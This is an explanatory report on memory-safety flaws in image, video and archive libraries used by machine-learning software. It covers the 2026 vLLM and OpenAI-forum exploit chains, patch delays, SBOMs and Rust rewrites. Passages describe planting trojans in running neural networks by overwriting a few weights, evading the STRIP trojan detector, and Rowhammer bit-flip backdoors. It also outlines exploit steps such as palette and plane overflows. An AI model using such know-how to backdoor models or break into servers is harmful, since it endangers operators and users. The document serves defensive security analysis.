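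| OpenCV | Incomplete rendering of some JPEGs | – | No | Missed face |
| libarchive | Heap corruption by a malformed archive | CVE-2016-1541 | Yes | Code execution |
| Malheur | Missing bounds check | – | Yes | Misclustering |
| Malheur | Lost precision | – | No | None found |
| Scikit-Learn | Lost precision | – | No | Wrong predictions |

### Writing into other people's data

The Malheur bug in the fifth row is the best evidence that a memory error can change a program's results. Malheur groups malware samples into families, using reports of what each sample did in a sandbox. It unpacks the reports with libarchive, then builds a *feature matrix*, a table of numbers with one row for each sample and one column for each measured property.

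Suppose Malheur is sorting 1,000 reports, one of them submitted by an attacker. With ordinary data poisoning, the attacker can choose the contents of that report and so control one row of the matrix. The other 999 rows come from other people's samples, but the whole matrix is in the same process's memory, so a write past the end of a buffer can overwrite any row it reaches. Stevens and colleagues therefore consider the memory error strictly more powerful than data poisoning. An attacker could use it to move somebody else's sample into the wrong family, or to scatter so many samples that the attacker's own no longer stands out.

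The researchers steered the fuzzer towards this result by making the program crash whenever a write fell inside the matrix. A single corrupted archive could overwrite values in the matrix. Fixes to libarchive and Malheur in 2016 stopped this attack, because both now reject such archives.

Stevens and colleagues ran their demonstration with address randomisation turned off, so a real attack would normally need an address leak as well. They also don't report how many samples ended up in the wrong family. They showed that a file can alter other people's data in memory, but not that an attacker can steer the final grouping on a normally configured machine.

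Probably no one would notice from the program's behaviour, since Malheur would finish and print its groups as usual. But an analyst might become suspicious if well-known samples landed in unexpected groups.

### What later work adds on silent manipulation

Xiao and colleagues describe, but don't demonstrate, two ways in which a memory error could change a classification. An attacker could overwrite the result after the model has computed it, or redirect the program so that it skips part of the model. They say an out-of-bounds write in OpenCV's BMP decoder could "potentially" allow the overwrite.

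Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, went further by changing a model's weights while TensorFlow was running it. They wanted to plant a *trojan*, a change that leaves the model behaving normally unless an input contains a secret mark, in which case the model gives the answer the attacker wants. They computed the new weights in advance by retraining only a few of the weights in a copy of the model.

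Costales and colleagues replaced only ten adjacent weights, or 40 bytes, in a model that detects malicious PDF files. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label to 93 per cent of marked files, while its accuracy on ordinary files fell only from 96.5 to 95.5 per cent. In a model that steers a car, replacing ten weights in each layer made it turn right for almost every marked picture, up from a third. A user checking either model's accuracy on ordinary inputs would see little difference. They also adapted their method to get past STRIP, a defence designed to detect trojans in running models.

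However, the attacker in this experiment can already run code on the machine, as an administrator if necessary, and has a copy of the model. The attacker can therefore search the process's memory for the weights and overwrite them precisely, which a malformed image file doesn't make possible. The experiment shows what an attacker might do after gaining code execution, and how hard it would be to detect, but not that a heap overflow alone can plant a trojan.

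Research on hardware faults also shows that a very small change in memory can compromise a model. *Rowhammer* flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby cells, and needs no bug in the software. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) finds that flipping one bit is enough to plant a trojan, and *GPUHammer* (2025) shows that Rowhammer can also tamper with weights in GPU memory. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped one bit in library code instead of in the weights, which degraded predictions whatever model was running. Defences that inspect the model missed the change. An ordinary heap overflow couldn't have made this change, because operating systems normally forbid writing to a program's code.

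Ahad and colleagues' attacks on an exam-grading program and a drone come closer to the original claim. They are described in the section on splitting programs by stage.

### Corrupted training

To corrupt training through a library, an attacker has to get a malformed file into the training data and trigger a memory error that affects training without crashing the program. Neither 2017 study demonstrated this. Stevens and colleagues did change what a model learned, but through lost precision rather than a memory error. They mixed two types of number in the training data for Scikit-Learn, a popular Python package for machine learning, and converting very large values drastically altered the model's coefficients. They found this bug by reading the code, since AFL doesn't work with Python.

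The best evidence on whether anyone would notice a memory error's effect on a model comes from *silent data corruption*, in which faulty hardware returns wrong results without an error message. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it affected the training of Gemini every week or two.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for such faults. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. During initial training, the *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce, stayed about the same on both, but the weights drifted apart. When they fine-tuned finished models, most performed about as well as those from the healthy machine. On some machines, however, the loss spiked, and in certain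 cases this ruined the weights completely. The researchers could measure the drift only because they had a healthy machine for comparison, which a normal training run doesn't have.

Some corruption is easy to see. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists NaNs and short spikes in the loss among the signs, and shows that repeating the latest training step can limit the harm. But a fault that causes only a small spike can still do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC* (2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues flipped bits in 100,000 values at one per cent of training steps and compared the loss with that of clean runs. Faults in most parts of the model caused a large jump that later faded. Faults in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that determine which words the model relates to one another, barely moved the loss at first but left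 the largest difference at the end.

Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and raise an alarm if the results differ. Together with their other checks, this adds 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. The check suits hardware faults that happen once and disappear, but it would probably miss a heap overflow that had changed a stored weight, because both computations would use the same wrong weight and agree. Xia and colleagues left stored weights and training data out of their experiments, though a faulty decoder might overwrite either.

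### Code execution through a BMP image

Xiao and colleagues achieved code execution with a flaw in the way OpenCV read BMP images.

Some BMP files contain a *palette*, a numbered list of colours, and each pixel then stores a number from the list instead of a full colour. OpenCV reserved space for 256 colours at four bytes each. It then copied as many colours as the file's header declared, without checking that the number was at most 256. Suppose the header declares 300:

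- Space in the buffer: 256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes
- Data written: 300 × 4 = 1,200 bytes
- Written past the end: 1,200 − 1,024 = 176 bytes

The attacker sets the length of the overflow through the number in the header, and its contents through the colours. 176 bytes is over four times as much as Costales and colleagues needed to write to plant a trojan in the PDF detector, although they could also choose exactly where to write.

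Programmers had known about this mistake for years. *PATCH* (Meissner, 2005) fixed it in Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems, by reducing any number above 256 to 256. The mistake also appeared in SDL, a library for games and graphics. *Fixed bug 4500* (Pisar) describes a file that declared 131,075 colours for a palette of 256. The fix was again a short check on the number.

The OpenCV flaw let Xiao and colleagues write to memory locations of their choice. When they gave a malicious image to `cpp_classification`, a sample program that comes with Caffe, the program opened a remote shell, a command line that an attacker can use from another computer. This is the strongest demonstration in either 2017 study, but the program was not a service in use, and the paper doesn't mention whether address randomisation was on. Many advisories offer less proof. The NVD entry for the vLLM flaw,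 for instance, lists a crash as a definite result and code execution only as a potential one. The two attacks of 2026 in the next section provide more recent evidence.

Whether anyone notices the attack depends on what the attacker does next. A remote shell needs a network connection, which monitoring software may flag. Costales and colleagues kept their changes to the weights small partly because large transfers also attract attention.

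### How developers responded

In Stevens and colleagues' study, only the three bugs that could crash a program or allow code execution received CVE numbers. Bugs that only changed results, including the Malheur memory error, received none, and developers closed many of the reports as "WONTFIX". The researchers' slides, also titled *Summoning Demons*, quote a reply to one report of possible code execution, in which the developers wrote that security was important but "currently it's not among our top priorities".

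The two groups disagree about how OpenCV's developers responded. According to Stevens and colleagues, the developers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities by January 2016 and promised to address them in future releases. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Stevens's group had not found or released any vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers had confirmed.

Other people's records partly explain the difference. In August 2017, Bonaccorso (2017) wrote in Debian's *Bug#872043* that the people who reported CVE-2016-1516 weren't helping OpenCV's developers identify the problem, despite several reminders. The developers may therefore have accepted the report without being able to locate the bug. In May 2018, Babioch (2018), handling the same flaw for SUSE, another Linux distributor, concluded that a large OpenCV change had apparently fixed it, but he could not tell which lines were the fix.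 That change had also repaired one of the flaws reported by Xiao and colleagues. GitLab's *CVE-2016-1516* (2021) links to the same change and lists 3.3.1.11 as the first safe version of OpenCV's Python package.

The flaw's severity is also uncertain. Its CVE entry mentions code execution, but *Bug 1443528 (CVE-2016-1516)*, written for Red Hat by Mariš (2017), describes only a way to crash OpenCV applications. Red Hat rated the impact low and decided not to fix it.

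## Two attacks through image and video decoders in 2026, and why the fixes came late

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues used a BMP image to take over a sample program. In 2026, security researchers showed that decoders could give an attacker control of software in everyday use. One attack could use a video to take over a vLLM server. In the other, researchers used a photograph to break into OpenAI's help forum, then reached staff accounts and an internal code repository. In both cases, the decoder's developers had already changed the faulty code, but the change hadn't reached the server.

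### A video that could take over a vLLM server

Some models served by vLLM accept video. The user sends a link, vLLM downloads the file, and OpenCV decodes it with a copy of FFmpeg bundled with OpenCV. On 2 February 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The attack combines an address leak in vLLM with a heap overflow in FFmpeg.

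The leak needs no memory error. Python's default description of an object includes its memory address. When Pillow can't recognise an uploaded image, its error message includes this description of the object that holds the file, and vLLM sent that message back to the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, knowing this heap address cuts the guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from 4 billion to about 8. A wrong guess usually crashes the process, and an operator who would notice millions of crashes might mistake eight for an ordinary fault.

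The overflow is in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also store the frames of a video. The decoder keeps brightness and colour in separate buffers called planes. Because the eye is less sensitive to colour, each colour plane often has half the width and half the height of the brightness plane, and so a quarter of the size. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) gives the sizes for a frame of 150 by 64 pixels:

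- Brightness plane: 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes
- Colour plane: 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes
- Written past the end if brightness goes into a colour plane: 9,600 − 2,400 = 7,200 bytes

A JPEG2000 file can contain a table that assigns each channel to a plane. FFmpeg followed this table without checking that the chosen plane was large enough, so an attacker could assign the brightness data to a colour plane too small to hold it, causing an overflow. The attacker controls the length of the overflow by choosing the frame size. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the attacker can then overwrite a function pointer and run commands on the server.

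The OSV entry also lists OpenJPEG, a separate JPEG2000 library, as affected. But Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the overflow to CVE-2025-9951, which covers FFmpeg's own decoder. Someone who updated only OpenJPEG would probably still have been exposed.

The attack works on vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, and only on servers that run a video model. vLLM requires no login by default, and according to GitLab, setting an access key didn't prevent the attack, because one type of request reached the decoder before vLLM checked the key. Red Hat lists three of its own AI products as potentially affected. OX Security wrote of millions of servers in its headline, but the nearest figure in its article is three million downloads of vLLM a month. One server can account for many downloads, and many servers have no video model, so the number at risk may have been far smaller.

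Version 0.14.1 moves to an OpenCV release that fixes the overflow. It also removes memory addresses from the error messages, which alone would have made the attack harder but left the overflow in place. OX Security suggested that operators who couldn't update turn off the video model, while Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards.

None of these advisories reports an attack on a real server. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9951 (GCVE-0-2025-9951)* (2025) reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that covers only the FFmpeg flaw. In September 2025, CISA knew of a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is exploitable, but recorded no active exploitation.

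A successful attacker would normally control vLLM's API server first, not the processes that hold the model's weights, but could still read the copy of the model stored on disk.

### From a photograph to an OpenAI repository

libheif is a C++ library that decodes HEIC, the format in which iPhones save photographs, and AVIF, a format for images on the web. In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron used it to break into OpenAI's help forum, as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe. They chose the forum because people could log in to it with their OpenAI accounts, and they suspected that this login could lead further. The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used program that they had examined before and found hard to attack. They looked for a weak dependency instead.

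The attack had four steps:

1. Discourse checks most uploaded images with a tool called FastImage, which can't read HEIC. It therefore passed HEIC files to ImageMagick, a general image converter, and ImageMagick passed them to libheif.
2. A malformed image caused a heap overflow in libheif. This gave the researchers code execution on the forum's server, and with it administrative access to the forum.
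3. A misconfiguration in OpenAI's sign-on system let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in there. (Codex is OpenAI's programming agent.)
4. One OpenAI employee had connected Codex to the code-hosting service GitHub. Through that connection the researchers opened a harmless pull request, a proposed change to the code, in OpenAI's main internal repository.

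The memory error accounts for only the second step. By itself, it would have exposed the forum and its data. The sign-on flaw, which had nothing to do with images, allowed someone who controlled the forum to take over OpenAI accounts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, reports that any service with an OpenAI login could have been the way in. The last step needed no further flaw, because the employee had already given Codex access to the repository. The researchers never went through the servers that run OpenAI's models.

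The dates below come from both accounts.

| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 finds that Discourse's copy of libheif lacks some security fixes |
| 24 July | The same model writes an exploit that works only with address randomisation off |
| 24 July, evening | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5, which gets an exploit working on a local computer within three hours |
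| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the attack to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter a staff account, open the pull request and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready and adds a sandbox for image processing |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes an advisory |
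| 8 August | Debian, the Linux distribution on which Discourse's server image is based, repairs libheif |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |

OpenAI broke the attack chain on the day of the report by fixing the sign-on flaw, two weeks before Debian fixed the decoder. The $6,500 bounty was for the sign-on flaw alone. OpenAI said its bounty programme explicitly excluded tests against the forum, which Discourse hosts. The amount therefore doesn't indicate what a memory error in an image library is worth.

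It isn't certain which libheif flaw the researchers used. Cornelißen names CVE-2026-32882, but Intruder's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read, while rootxharsh and colleagues describe a heap overflow that allowed both reading and writing. The flaw in Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026) matches their description more closely, because libheif copied all the data the file supplied into a buffer sized from the image's declared dimensions. Both entries appeared on 19 May, and libheif 1.22.0 fixed both flaws.

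### How hard the libheif attacks were

Hacktron then looked for libheif in other products. Its *HEIF Heist*, which names the whole group of attacks, lists code execution at Slack and Meta, in the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, and in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. An attacker needed an account on Discourse but not on Next.js. Where code execution failed, an attacker could sometimes still read other users' data from the server's memory.

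Even with AI, an attacker has to work out which version of libheif a server runs and tailor the images to it, and some of Hacktron's attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. But with current AI models, an exploit took one to three days from the first probe to code execution. Cornelißen quotes the team as saying that skilled human guidance remained important, and notes that people chose the targets and the strategy.

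The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is striking, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The team tried each model on one task, and they had already learned from several failed sessions by the time Opus 5 came out. The one-to-three-day figure covers more targets and is better evidence that such attacks now take less effort.

The thousands of uploads crashed the image software repeatedly, which should have exposed the attacks. To Hacktron's knowledge, only the shopping platform Shopify noticed, as Cornelißen also reports. Many services restart a crashed image process automatically, so an operator who doesn't count the crashes won't see a pattern.

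The image-parsing library libheif and a related library, libde265, are written in C and C++, but Johnson (2026), in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw*, wrote for the news site CyberScoop that they parse C and C++ software. Hacktron uses the name HEIF Heist for attacks on many flaws across several versions, and expects more, but the article simplifies it to a single flaw that the latest libheif has patched. In October, Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *WordPress HEIC Attack Can Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a demonstration of a similar attack on WordPress, the publishing software behind many websites.

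The libheif attacks matter to machine-learning platforms mainly because they show that a server can have an image decoder its operators don't know about. A platform that opens images only with a standard copy of Pillow doesn't use libheif, because Pillow decodes AVIF with a different library, libavif, and needs an add-on to open HEIC. But a website in front of the model might use libheif if it makes thumbnails of users' uploads.

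### Private copies inside packages

People usually install Python packages as *wheels*, archives that contain code already compiled for a particular kind of computer. One wheel has to run on many versions of Linux, which come with different versions of the common libraries, so its builders copy the native libraries it needs into the archive. This makes installation easy, but each package has its own copies, which operating system updates don't change.

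The FFmpeg in vLLM's OpenCV package was such a copy, from the 5.1 series. An administrator could have updated FFmpeg on the server itself and still have been open to the attack. To reach vLLM, the repair had to pass through four groups of people:

1. FFmpeg's developers correct the decoder.
2. OpenCV's packagers build a new wheel with the corrected FFmpeg.
3. vLLM's developers test the new OpenCV and require it in their next release.
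4. The operator of each server installs that release.

FFmpeg 8.0 and later don't have the flaw, a heap overflow in the JPEG2000 decoder. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) gives 9 September 2025 as the date it became public. vLLM's advisory followed 146 days later, and during that time new installations of vLLM still included the flaw.

Python projects had faced this problem before. In September 2023 Google fixed a heap overflow in its WebP image library, libwebp (CVE-2023-4863), that attackers were already exploiting. Pillow and OpenCV each bundled a copy of libwebp in their Python wheels. Pillow replaced its copy in version 10.0.1, and OpenCV's Python package did so in version 4.8.1.78. A program that used both packages had two vulnerable copies, so updating Pillow alone left OpenCV's in place. Hacktron cites the flaw as a precedent for its own work.

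Projects in other programming languages face the same difficulty. Next.js uses libheif through sharp, a JavaScript image package. When the Next.js developers learned in August 2026 that an AVIF image could let an attacker run code, no repaired version of sharp was available. They brought forward a planned security release and disabled AVIF processing until the projects they depended on supplied a fix (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026, *August 2026 Security Release*). This had little effect on websites, which could still deliver AVIF files unchanged.

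A fix can also be delayed at installation. Discourse advised people who run their own forum to rebuild the whole installation, because the usual update through the web page might replace Discourse but leave the old libheif in place. An administrator who clicked "update" and saw the newest version number could reasonably have thought the flaw was fixed.

### Fixes that distributions missed or postponed

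A Linux distribution such as Debian collects thousands of programs and libraries and keeps the same versions for the life of a release, so that updates don't break working software. When a library's developers fix a security flaw, the distribution *backports* the fix, copying only that change into the older version, but someone first has to recognise the change as a security fix.

The libheif fix was easy to miss. rootxharsh and colleagues found that libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code in 2025 without recording that the change was related to security. Debian's packagers then had no particular reason to copy it, and Discourse built its server image on Debian. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the fix was missing when the team asked it to inspect the installed package.

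Developers sometimes don't label a security fix as one, either to avoid alerting attackers or because they don't realise the bug was dangerous. But the changed lines are public, and an attacker can compare them with the older code that a distribution still ships. AI models now make that comparison quick. As a result, a busy packager is more likely to miss the flaw than a determined attacker is.

A clear label doesn't guarantee a quick backport either. Debian and Ubuntu both knew that the JPEG2000 flaw might allow code execution. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* records that the packagers classed it as a "minor issue" and chose to wait for FFmpeg's developers to fix the older series. Every Debian release was still vulnerable when vLLM's advisory came out in February 2026. Ubuntu fixed its 2024 long-term release but decided not to fix the three before it because the backport was "too intrusive", meaning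 that the old code differed so much that copying the change risked breaking something else.

Debian called the flaw minor and Red Hat rated the vLLM attack critical, and both judgements are defensible. On a personal computer, an attacker has to persuade someone to open an unfamiliar video and then get past address randomisation. vLLM downloaded the video automatically and also gave the attacker a memory address. How dangerous a library flaw is depends on the program using the library, and a distribution's packagers can't examine every program that might use FFmpeg.

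How quickly libheif was fixed depended on the distributor. Debian's *CVE-2026-47178* describes another heap overflow in the library, present from version 1.19.0 to 1.21.2. Ubuntu fixed it on 29 June (*USN-8479-1*, 2026). Debian fixed it forty days later, in its 8 August update, which according to Cornelißen also covered eleven other libheif flaws.

Dropping backports and always installing the newest version can also be risky. libheif 1.22.0, which repaired the flaws published in May, had a new heap overflow, the one that affected Next.js. Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) explains that for images with several layers of transparency, libheif could reserve one byte per pixel and then write two. A transparency layer of 100 by 100 pixels would get 10,000 bytes of space for 20,000 bytes of data. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and version 1.23.2 repaired it.

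The affected versions start at 1.22.0, so Debian's 1.19.8 didn't have this flaw, though it had others. In the summer of 2026, an operator could choose between an old libheif that lacked some fixes and a newer one with a new overflow. By late November, Debian had moved its stable release to libheif 1.23.6 instead of continuing to patch the old version.

### What dependency scanners see

Many companies rely on *dependency scanners*, programs that list the software a project uses and look up each item in a database of known flaws. A scanner can miss a flaw if either the list or the database is incomplete, and both problems occurred in these cases.

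| Decoder | How it reached the server | Why a scan could miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg in vLLM | Private copy inside the OpenCV package | The list of Python packages names OpenCV and not FFmpeg |
| libheif in Discourse | Debian package that ImageMagick needs | Discourse's own dependency lists don't mention libheif |
| libheif in Next.js | Through the JavaScript package sharp | The CVE entry appeared 24 days after Next.js published its fix |

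Discourse, like most projects, keeps *lockfiles*, which record the exact version of every package it installs. Cornelißen points out that libheif is in none of them because it came with the operating system. A scanner that inspects the complete server image would have listed libheif. It could also have flagged the flaw before the attack if the researchers used either of the two likely ones, whose CVE entries dated from 19 May. But Debian had no fixed package until 8 August.

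Some flaws never get a CVE number that a scanner could look up. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-1F4FF2* tracks another heap overflow in libheif, in the code that writes AVIF files. The identifier is a temporary one that Debian generated. In September 2026, Debian's stable releases were still vulnerable, but its newest libheif package was not.

Version numbers can produce false alarms too. Debian fixed CVE-2026-47178 in package version 1.19.8-1+deb13u1. A scanner that compares only "1.19.8" with the affected range of 1.19.0 to 1.21.2 will still report the flaw. After enough such warnings, people may start to ignore the scanner.

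Even a flaw with a CVE number can be hard to find by type. NVD classifies the vLLM attack only as exposure of sensitive information in a log file, while GitLab also lists the heap overflow. A researcher who counted memory errors by NVD category would miss the best-documented one in vLLM.

### Bills of materials for Python packages

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. PEP 770, the packaging standard that reported 16 undetected libraries in Pillow, gives SBOMs a fixed place inside a Python package. A scanner can then look there for the names and versions of the bundled libraries.

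Such a list would have helped most with vLLM. If the OpenCV package had declared its copy of FFmpeg 5.1, a scanner could have matched it with CVE-2025-9951 from September 2025 onwards, almost five months before vLLM's advisory. The scanner would have given the same warning for every other Python program that used the same OpenCV package, even if its developers had never thought about video.

An SBOM would have helped Discourse much less. The server image already had a record of its Debian packages, including libheif, but Discourse lacked a repaired package from Debian. An SBOM also can't show whether a program ever calls the vulnerable function. A vLLM server would get the same FFmpeg warning with or without a video model, although only a server with one was open to the attack.

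PEP 770 lets each project decide whether to include an SBOM. auditwheel can write one as it copies native libraries into Linux wheels, because it already has the list of files to copy. Developers still have to add entries by hand for code they paste into their own source tree or link in while compiling. Wheels already published don't gain an SBOM, so for years scanners won't be able to identify the libraries bundled in older versions that programs still depend on.

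### Protection before the patch arrives

An SBOM shortens the wait for a fix but can't eliminate it, and unreported flaws have no fix. Operators can reduce the danger until a fix is available. Next.js switched off a format, and Hacktron recommends disabling HEIC and AVIF wherever a service doesn't need them. ImageMagick administrators can restrict the accepted formats in a policy file. Cornelißen suggests monitoring how often image processes crash, which might have revealed Hacktron's uploads at companies other than Shopify.

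A service that needs a format, such as a photo site for iPhone users or a model that analyses video, cannot simply switch it off. Hacktron advises such services to decode images in a sandbox that they discard after use. Discourse added its sandbox within two days of the report, as a second defence alongside the repaired library.

Discourse already ran the decoder in a separate process, because it called ImageMagick as a command, but the researchers still gained administrative access to the forum. Such a process normally runs under the same account as Discourse and can access the same files, so separating it protects little unless its privileges are also limited.

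## Rewriting libraries in memory-safe languages: what it prevents and what it costs

Discourse's sandbox limits what an attacker can do with the next flaw in libheif, whereas rewriting the decoder in a memory-safe language would remove most such flaws. Developers usually choose Rust because it runs at about the speed of C and a Rust library can offer its callers the same functions as the C library it replaces. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows exploit memory errors in C or C++. Wallach runs a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to translate old C code into Rust automatically.

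### How Rust prevents memory errors

Rust enforces some rules when it compiles a program and others while the program runs.

The first compile-time rule is *ownership*. Every block on the heap has exactly one owner, which is a variable in the program. When the owner goes out of use, Rust frees the block. A program can also free it early or pass it to a new owner, but it can't use the old variable afterwards:

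```rust
let row = vec![128u8; 6];   // "row" owns a block of six bytes
drop(row);                  // the program gives the block back
let first = row[0];         // the compiler rejects this line
```

The equivalent C program compiles, and its last line is a use after free. The same rule prevents a program from freeing a block twice.

The second rule is *borrowing*, which lets other code use a block without owning it. At any moment a block can have several borrowers that only read it, or one borrower that writes to it, and no borrower may outlast the owner. Suppose a decoder keeps a pointer to the current row of pixels while another function enlarges the image buffer. Enlarging a buffer can move it to a new address, so the decoder's pointer may refer to freed memory. Rust rejects this code because the enlarging function needs to write to the buffer while the row pointer is still in use.

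The compiler can't tell how many rows an uploaded file will contain, so Rust also does *bounds checks* while the program runs, using the length stored with each array. In the earlier example of a 12-byte image buffer, the first write past the twelfth byte would fail the check, and the program would *panic*, or stop in a controlled way, before changing anything outside the buffer. A programmer can instead have the check return an error, so that the program rejects the file and keeps running.

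The Rust compiler cannot check some operations, such as calling a C function or following a raw address that came from one. Rust allows them only inside a block marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for getting them right. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside the block. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), so reviewers can concentrate on a small part of the program.

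### What happens to each kind of flaw

The table takes flaws from the earlier sections and gives the likely result if the same mistake occurred in Rust without `unsafe`.

| Flaw | Earlier example | In safe Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Heap overflow | Too many colours in a BMP palette (OpenCV) | Controlled stop, or an error that the program can handle |
| Out-of-bounds read | Tensor larger than its data (Ollama) | Controlled stop, or an error that the program can handle |
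| Use after free, double free | CVE-2016-1516 (OpenCV) | The compiler rejects the code |
| Integer overflow | Size of a 40,000 × 40,000 image | The number still wraps round in an ordinary release build, but the oversized write then fails its bounds check |
| Null pointer | 51 flaws in the survey of seven libraries | The programmer has to deal with the missing value, but can choose to stop the program |
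| Memory leak | 133 flaws in the same survey | Less likely, but still possible |
| Endless loop | `pad()` in NumPy | No change |
| Wrong output | Face missing from a badly rendered JPEG | No change |
| Address in an error message | vLLM | No change |

A controlled stop is much better than code execution, but it is still a denial of service. An attacker who can upload a file that makes the decoder panic can upload it again each time the service restarts. Panics can also cause outages without an attack. Wallach cites a Rust program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The program used a shortcut that stops it if a value is missing, and this led to an outage in November 2025.

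Of the 683 repaired flaws that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues classified, a rewrite in a memory-safe language would have dealt directly with the 102 buffer errors and uses after free. That small share understates the benefit, because the 102 include most of the flaws that could give an attacker control of a machine. A rewrite would have left all 36 infinite loops, which memory safety does not prevent. For example, CVE-2017-12852, an endless loop in NumPy, was in code written in Python, which is already memory-safe.

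### Where the guarantees end

Rust can't check what a C or C++ program passes to it. A Rust replacement for libjpeg, for example, would have to rely on the addresses and length that torchvision gives it. If the length were wrong, Rust would check every access against the wrong limit. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, which describes a translation tool, notes that wrappers for C callers often have to use `unsafe` for this reason.

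Hand-written assembly is another gap. Video decoders do much of their arithmetic in assembly, instructions written for one kind of processor, because it is faster than compiled code. dav1d, a popular decoder for the AV1 video format, has about 50,000 lines of C and 250,000 of assembly. Its Rust port, rav1d, kept the assembly. Crane (2024), in *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder*, argues that this is acceptable because most exploitable bugs have been in the code that parses the format, which checks values before passing them to the assembly. The FFmpeg flaws described earlier support this argument, since the mistakes in the MagicYUV, JPEG2000 and ON2AVC decoders were miscalculated or unchecked sizes, not faults in the pixel or sound arithmetic.

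Nobody outside Nvidia can rewrite cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations, because Nvidia doesn't publish the source. Most GPU kernels are written in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, rather than Rust.

Some parts of the AI stack already use Rust, especially those that read text and files. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, uses it for its tokenizers library, which splits text into the units a language model reads, and for safetensors, a file format for weights. Unlike a pickle, a safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of them. Hugging Face's Candle framework runs whole models from Rust. But tokenizers has long relied on a C library to match patterns in text, and Candle calls CUDA kernels when it uses an Nvidia GPU.

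Even code without `unsafe` depends on Rust's compiler and standard library being correct. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find memory errors in the standard library, some of which purely safe code could trigger. The library's own `unsafe` code relied on assumptions that didn't always hold, such as that a caller's function would never panic. Anthropic then asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, and Claude found dozens of counterexamples. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, a five-line program that reads freed memory because of a compiler bug more than seven years old. These bugs probably give an attacker little help against an image decoder, because an uploaded picture can't change the decoder's source code, which would already have to contain the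 unusual code that triggers the bug.

In 2025 Google discovered a buffer overflow in the `unsafe` code of CrabbyAVIF, a Rust decoder for AVIF images. The flaw could have allowed code execution, and The Hacker News (2025) reports its severity as 8.1 out of 10. Google fixed it before any public release. Vander Stoep counts it as the only potential memory vulnerability found so far in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, a rate of 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

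The gap is so wide that it hardly matters that the Rust rate is based on one flaw, or that researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. Even with five more flaws, the Rust rate would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than C's. Code in `unsafe` blocks also looks less dangerous than C. At C's rate, the roughly 200,000 lines in those blocks would contain about 200 vulnerabilities.

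### Porting a video decoder: labour and speed

rav1d is the best-documented port of a large decoder. Prossimo, a memory-safety project of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, worked on it with the software company Immunant, where Crane is chief technology officer. They kept dav1d's interface, so that existing programs could switch without changes.

1. A tool called c2rust translated the C mechanically into Rust. The result worked at once, but it was almost as unsafe as the original.
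2. The developers replaced the unsafe code by hand, a piece at a time, and ran dav1d's tests on every change.
3. They reorganised how the decoder's threads, the parts of a program that run simultaneously, share memory. In dav1d, several threads write to different parts of the same buffer. Rust normally forbids a second writer even if the two never touch the same byte. The team built a special wrapper that checks for overlaps during testing. In the released version it checks only that each access stays inside the buffer, so a mistake could garble the data but not overflow the buffer.

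The team had planned for about 7 person-months and needed more than 20, or about 0.4 person-months for each thousand of the 50,000 lines of C. Most of the developers were Rust experts who had never worked on a video format, so a codec specialist advised them.

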